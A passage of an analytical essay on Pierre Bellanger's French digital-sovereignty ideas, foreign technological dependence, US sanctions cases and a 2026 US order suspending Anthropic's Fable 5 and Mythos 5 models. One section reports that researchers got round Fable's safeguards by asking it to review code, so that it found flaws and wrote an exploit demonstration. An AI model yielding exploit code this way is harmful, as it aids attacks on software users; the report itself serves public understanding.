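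Bortzmeyer then asked whose sovereignty the system would serve. It could not both protect citizens with strong encryption and contain back doors that let the state read their messages. The sponsors had promised a more effective fight against terrorism and better protection of liberties without addressing this conflict. Bellanger has the same difficulty, because he wants encryption to restore private secrecy but uses the encrypted app Telegram as one of his main examples of French weakness. In 2016 Islamic State used Telegram to call for the killing of about forty named French citizens, and the app's owners refused to remove the message.

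According to the LinuxFr article, the head of ANSSI called the sovereign operating system "nonsense" and rejected the idea of filling one with "dirty stuff" for the intelligence services. The junior minister for digital affairs did not believe in it either. ANSSI's opinion carries particular weight because the agency had built such a system itself and Bellanger was counting on its engineers to design the sovereign encryption.

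The cost is uncertain. A witness at a later Assemblée nationale hearing cited a university study that put the cost of an operating system at about €800 million. He said this was roughly the cost of three ransomware attacks like the one that had cost the building-materials company Saint-Gobain €250 million. France could afford €800 million, but the comparison holds only if a French system would have prevented the attacks, and criminals write ransomware for Linux too. The state would also have to keep updating the system and persuade people to use it. Bortzmeyer saw no demand from users and noted that the few deputies who answered their email used Yahoo or Gmail addresses.

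The request for a report remained in the law of 7 October 2016 as article 29, with a deadline of 7 January 2017. In April the opposition deputy Lionel Tardy (2017) wrote in *Question écrite n° 103904* that the government seemed, "without great surprise", to have missed the deadline, and asked whether the report would still appear. His question lapsed in June, at the end of the parliamentary term, with no recorded answer. At the 2019 hearing the inquiry's chairman told Bellanger that neither the commissariat nor the operating system had come about.

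Parliament gave people individual rights over their data rather than the common ownership Bellanger proposed. Article 54 of *Loi 2016-1321 République numérique* (2016) gives every person the right to decide and control how others use their personal data, which is close to the "bag of marbles" model he wanted to replace. The Sénat inquiry that heard him did not adopt his plan either. Its five headline recommendations include a temporary forum on digital strategy, a framework law and better protection for personal data, but not common ownership or an operating system.

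### What the state did instead

The 2016 law also encouraged public bodies to use free software, one of the seven emergency measures in Bellanger's article. Stéfane Fermigier, who co-chaired the free-software industry's national council, said in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 80* (2021) that he had seen no concrete effect. A new government unit for free software was to have three staff.

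Fermigier also gave a reason to doubt that the operating system is the key. Much of Android is already free software, and a French company was selling refurbished phones with Google's apps removed. But phone users expect mail, calendars and photo storage, which run on remote servers, so Google and Microsoft can publish their code and still keep customers tied to these services. This supports Bellanger's idea of the *résogiciel*, in which power comes from combining software with networks and services, but it also means that a French operating system alone would have left much of that power with Google and Microsoft.

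By 2026 the state was putting more effort into measuring its digital dependence. In January Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, and Clément Beaune, the high commissioner for strategy and planning, set up an observatory of digital sovereignty, which began surveying companies in May, according to the Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan's *Observatoire de la souveraineté numérique* (2026). An Assembly inquiry into digital dependence heard 112 people in 45 hearings, its chairman said in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 47*. At an earlier hearing, the national audit court had asked the government's digital directorate for a costed sovereignty strategy.

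The directorate has also built La Suite Numérique, a set of office tools that includes word processing, video calls and AI. According to Pezziardi's *Bâtir une souveraineté numérique en urgence, c'est possible !*, half a million officials use it every day. Other European organisations can adopt and improve it. In 2016, Bortzmeyer described five possible outcomes, from a vote that everyone forgot within a month to a compulsory system full of back doors. La Suite comes closest to the one he thought least likely, in which the state would put money and people into free, shared software.

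## Warnings about foreign digital power and artificial intelligence

### Three empires and a larder

On 7 November 2019, six months after the Senate hearing, Bellanger gave a speech about the foreign powers he thought were already governing France's data. It was called "Trois empires et un garde-manger" ("three empires and a larder"). The empires were the United States, China and Russia, and the larder they fed from was Europe. He called the three countries cyber-empires, meaning states that control their own data, software, encryption, servers and chips and extend that control over others.

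None of the three countries strictly met the definition. American companies designed the most advanced chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of them. China had its own platforms but could not buy the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML made. Russia fitted the definition least. It had its own search engine and social networks, and a law that took effect six days before the speech let the government cut the Russian internet off from the rest of the world. But Russian chip designers relied on foreign factories. Bellanger's description is more useful as a ranking of who depends on whom.

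Europe ranks low in software. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), from the Assemblée nationale's inquiry into digital dependence, has better figures than Bellanger had in 2019. Its rapporteur, the Green deputy Cyrielle Chatelain, put European companies' purchases of American software and cloud services at €264 billion. French public bodies spend about €1.5 billion a year on software from outside Europe, and she estimated that they could already replace €1 billion worth of that software. Ministries depend heavily on Microsoft, Oracle and VMware for general software, but less on foreign suppliers for their most critical programs.

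In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question of July 2026, the deputy Valentin said that three American providers held about 70 percent of the European cloud market in 2025, and that European providers had held 25 percent in 2017. He called the change a regression, but these figures don't show that the European share fell, because about 30 percent of the 2025 market was left for all other providers, including European ones.

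Bellanger also said that any data a company collects are open to its home state. He gave no evidence for this claim, which is too strong for the United States. Chatelain reported that in the second half of 2025 the American government sent Microsoft more than 5,500 requests for data and Google more than 60,000, of which Google met 89 percent. Access is therefore routine, but the government usually has to ask and sometimes doesn't get what it wants. The totals don't show how many requests concerned French users. Intelligence agencies also obtain data secretly, as the Snowden documents showed. But a company can't hand over messages it can't read, which is one reason people use encrypted apps such as Skyrock's own Skred.

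He named three currencies of digital power: security, data and money. The comparison makes sense if one can be exchanged for another, as sometimes happens. A free app, for example, collects its users' data and uses them to earn advertising revenue. Security and money were linked in 2026, when some EU governments opposed using a European law against American sanctions because they feared higher tariffs in return. But no one can say how much data a given amount of protection is worth, so the comparison is useful for describing such bargains, not for predicting their outcomes.

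### Cutting off a country, a company and a judge

Bellanger gave two examples of how an empire could cut off people who depended on it. In one, Adobe, the American company behind Photoshop, told customers in Venezuela in October 2019 that it would close their accounts on the 28th to comply with American sanctions. That day, Adobe announced that Washington had granted it a licence to continue, so the danger had passed by the time Bellanger spoke. The case still shows that a presidential order aimed at a government can threaten a freelance designer's access to software within weeks.

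The other was Huawei, the Chinese phone and network company. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in May 2019, and Google stopped supplying its apps for new Huawei phones. Huawei kept using the free part of Android and developed its own system, HarmonyOS. It recovered in China, where Google's services were already unavailable, but lost most of its customers in Europe. This supports Bellanger's warning but is less encouraging for his sovereign operating system, because even with a huge home market, Huawei could not persuade Europeans to do without Google's services.

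Both targets were adversaries of the United States, but in August 2025 Washington did the same to a citizen of an allied country. It imposed sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, for authorising arrest warrants against the Israeli prime minister and a former defence minister. "My personal life has become a laboratory of the loss of sovereignty", Guillou said. He told the Assembly inquiry that Booking and Expedia had cancelled his hotel reservations and that he had lost access to the major music and film services. Google confirmed that he could not open a Gmail account. He also lost his bank card, because nearly all French cards use the Visa or Mastercard network as well as the French one.

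Guillou thought threatening a few officials was a greater danger than disconnecting millions of people. A judge or a European competition official who has seen what happened to him may hesitate to sign a decision that Washington dislikes. Targeting a few people is also much easier than the disconnections in Bellanger's examples, because American companies lose only a handful of customers rather than a whole market.

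Guillou's case also exposes a gap in Bellanger's plan. Two French insurance companies, one of them Axa, stopped reimbursing his medical expenses without telling him, although the treatment took place in Europe and he wasn't paying in dollars. Guillou believed they wanted to protect their business in the United States. A 1996 European regulation could have forbidden them to comply with the sanctions if the European Commission had extended it to cover them. France, Belgium and Slovenia were in favour, but the Commission had not acted. Storing data in France under French encryption would not have helped Guillou, because French companies made the decision.

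The inquiry also considered a "kill switch", an American order cutting off services to the whole of Europe. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, said such a cutoff would be suicidal for the company and its probability was extremely low or even nil. Europe may account for about a third of the big American technology companies' revenue, so they would certainly resist. But as she also said, Microsoft is not the American government, and it would have to obey a lawful order.

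Experts disagree about how long Europe could cope if it were cut off from American technology. Google has promised its cloud customers access to its code if it has to stop serving them, and some services run by French companies on American technology are supposed to keep working for a time without updates. Philippe Limantour of Microsoft France thought the risks would take a matter of half-years to become serious. Damien Lucas, who runs the French cloud company Scaleway, was sceptical, because his engineers install 72 updates a day, many of them to fix security flaws. Vincent Strubel, the head of the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, said that nobody had a solution to a general cut-off. In 2026 France still had no estimate of the damage from the danger Bellanger had described seven years earlier, and the inquiry recommended that a committee of economists produce one.

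### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released three days earlier. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation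 in the use of export controls.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could do the same. It still trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned first to a group of American organisations, while Anthropic and the government were still discussing access for foreign partners.

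Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, computing power for official tests and staff to work on shared priorities. Bove (2026) quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wrote that the two weeks of talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Foreign customers did not take part in the talks.

French deputies raised the order in the Assembly within days. In a question to the government, *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*, Albertini said that AI was "no longer a market" but a weapon, and that cybersecurity was a cover for a strategy of domination. The economy minister, Roland Lescure, replied that the order might backfire, since it had also forced American companies to do without the model. He promised more investment in French and European AI and said that France's domestic intelligence service would replace the American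 software company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision. In another question that day, *Intelligence artificielle*, Balanant complained that AI collected material without consent, copied it without permission and looted with impunity, a complaint closer to Bellanger's image of the larder.

Albertini's charge of domination is hard to reconcile with the events. The order also cut Americans off from the models, lasted less than three weeks and affected products so new that few French organisations can have relied on them. But Bellanger's warning was about what a foreign government could do, whatever its reasons, and the US government withdrew a commercial product from customers all over the world in a single evening, without giving its maker a detailed explanation. On 8 July, a week after Fable's return, the inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, told his colleagues that the kill switch was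 no longer just a hypothesis. He was right about the power to cut off a service, but losing two new models for a few weeks is much less serious than losing email, payments and cloud storage.

Bellanger played no visible part in this debate. The inquiry did not hear him, and neither Albertini nor Balanant mentioned him. Latombe traced the inquiry's ideas to his own 2021 parliamentary report and to more than six years of trying to raise the alarm. Deputies had quoted Bellanger by name in 2016, so some of his vocabulary may have reached their successors indirectly. But the inquiry drew its main arguments from Guillou, the cloud companies and the ministries' accounts, and seems to have independently reached conclusions similar to Bellanger's.

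A sovereign operating system would not have brought Fable back. France would have needed a model of comparable ability, or at least one it could run on its own machines, where no foreign supplier could switch it off. France's best-known AI company, Mistral, has mostly non-European investors, as Valentin pointed out, and the inquiry proposed giving the state a special share that would allow it to block a sale. Computing power is another difficulty. The French grid operator has reserved 15 gigawatts for data centres, of which only 1.4 are for European operators. Another 9 are for investors who have not said who will use the machines, and Chatelain expected most of this capacity to go to the big American companies.

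In the 2019 speech, Bellanger coined the word *civilitaire*, from *civil* and *militaire*, to express his claim that civil and military technology can no longer be separated. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a good example because they share the same underlying model. Anthropic gave the version with fewer safeguards to selected partners for defending computer systems, and sold the other to the public with filters that block dangerous requests. As a precaution, the filters also block many harmless requests, and for two weeks the American government did not think they were good enough.

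Yet it then let the public version back on the market, so a government can still distinguish between uses of the same technology. Export law has done this for decades with "dual-use" goods, such as machine tools that can make parts for cars or missiles. Bellanger's stronger claim, that all software is partly military, would also be awkward at home, because a defence ministry could use it to claim authority over any software. His plan already gives the state a great deal of control over phones and encryption.

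### Assisted intelligence

Bellanger defines intelligence as what a machine cannot do. He therefore dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "assisted intelligence", in which a computer is like a bicycle that takes people further while they still do the riding. He expects the technology to bring great progress, but also the subjection of countries that use it without having sovereignty over it. He does not appear to have set out a fuller view in any prominent speech or article between 2023 and 2026, when chatbots came into general use.

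His definition limits intelligence to what no machine can do, so no machine could ever count as intelligent. It also means that human intelligence shrinks whenever a program masters a new task. Playing grandmaster chess would have required intelligence in 1980 but not today, although the players' brains work in the same way. The definition is more useful as career advice, since it is wise to work on what machines do badly. Bellanger gave radio stations similar advice in 2016, urging them to offer human company instead of predictable playlists.

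The bicycle comparison fits recent AI models poorly. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human security experts. The technique that led to the American order was, by the company's account, little more than asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws in it. The model found the flaws itself, in code that a person had chosen.

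A taxi would be a better comparison than a bicycle for this kind of work, because a passenger only chooses the destination, while a cyclist has to pedal and steer. Many people still use AI as Bellanger described, to improve a letter or check a calculation, so "assisted intelligence" remains a fair name for part of what it does. But the taxi also suits his argument about sovereignty better, because cyclists usually own their bicycles, whereas Fable's users depended on a company that had to stop serving them when its government ordered it to.

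### The middle classes

Bellanger also forecast that the network would do to the middle classes what globalisation had done to the working class, but he gave no date or number by which to test this. For years the forecast looked wrong, at least for the better-paid part of the French middle class. By 2020 France had more managers and professionals than manual workers for the first time. Clerks and shop staff may have had a different experience.

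Chatelain told the French inquiry in 2026 that nobody knew how quickly companies would adopt AI or which tasks it would affect. Some employers had announced redundancies and blamed them on AI, but the French Treasury had doubts about the link, and companies can have other reasons for blaming AI.

Redundancy announcements are also a poor measure of the change Bellanger predicted, because they leave out people whom employers would once have hired. Chatelain added that, as witnesses had acknowledged, no study had shown that AI raises companies' return on investment. Without such a gain, a company has less reason to replace its staff with AI, though it may do so in the hope of one.

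A clear fall in office jobs would not by itself show that AI caused it. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Even for factory jobs, economists still argue about how much of the loss came from foreign trade and how much from automation.

Bellanger argued that the network was draining jobs and wealth from France to the country that controlled it, which is the United States. If AI does go on to replace large numbers of office workers, he will have been right that they would suffer but wrong about the cause, because American companies can use the same software to replace their own office workers. Digital sovereignty could affect where the profits go and who taxes them, but it would not protect clerks at a French insurer from being replaced by French software.
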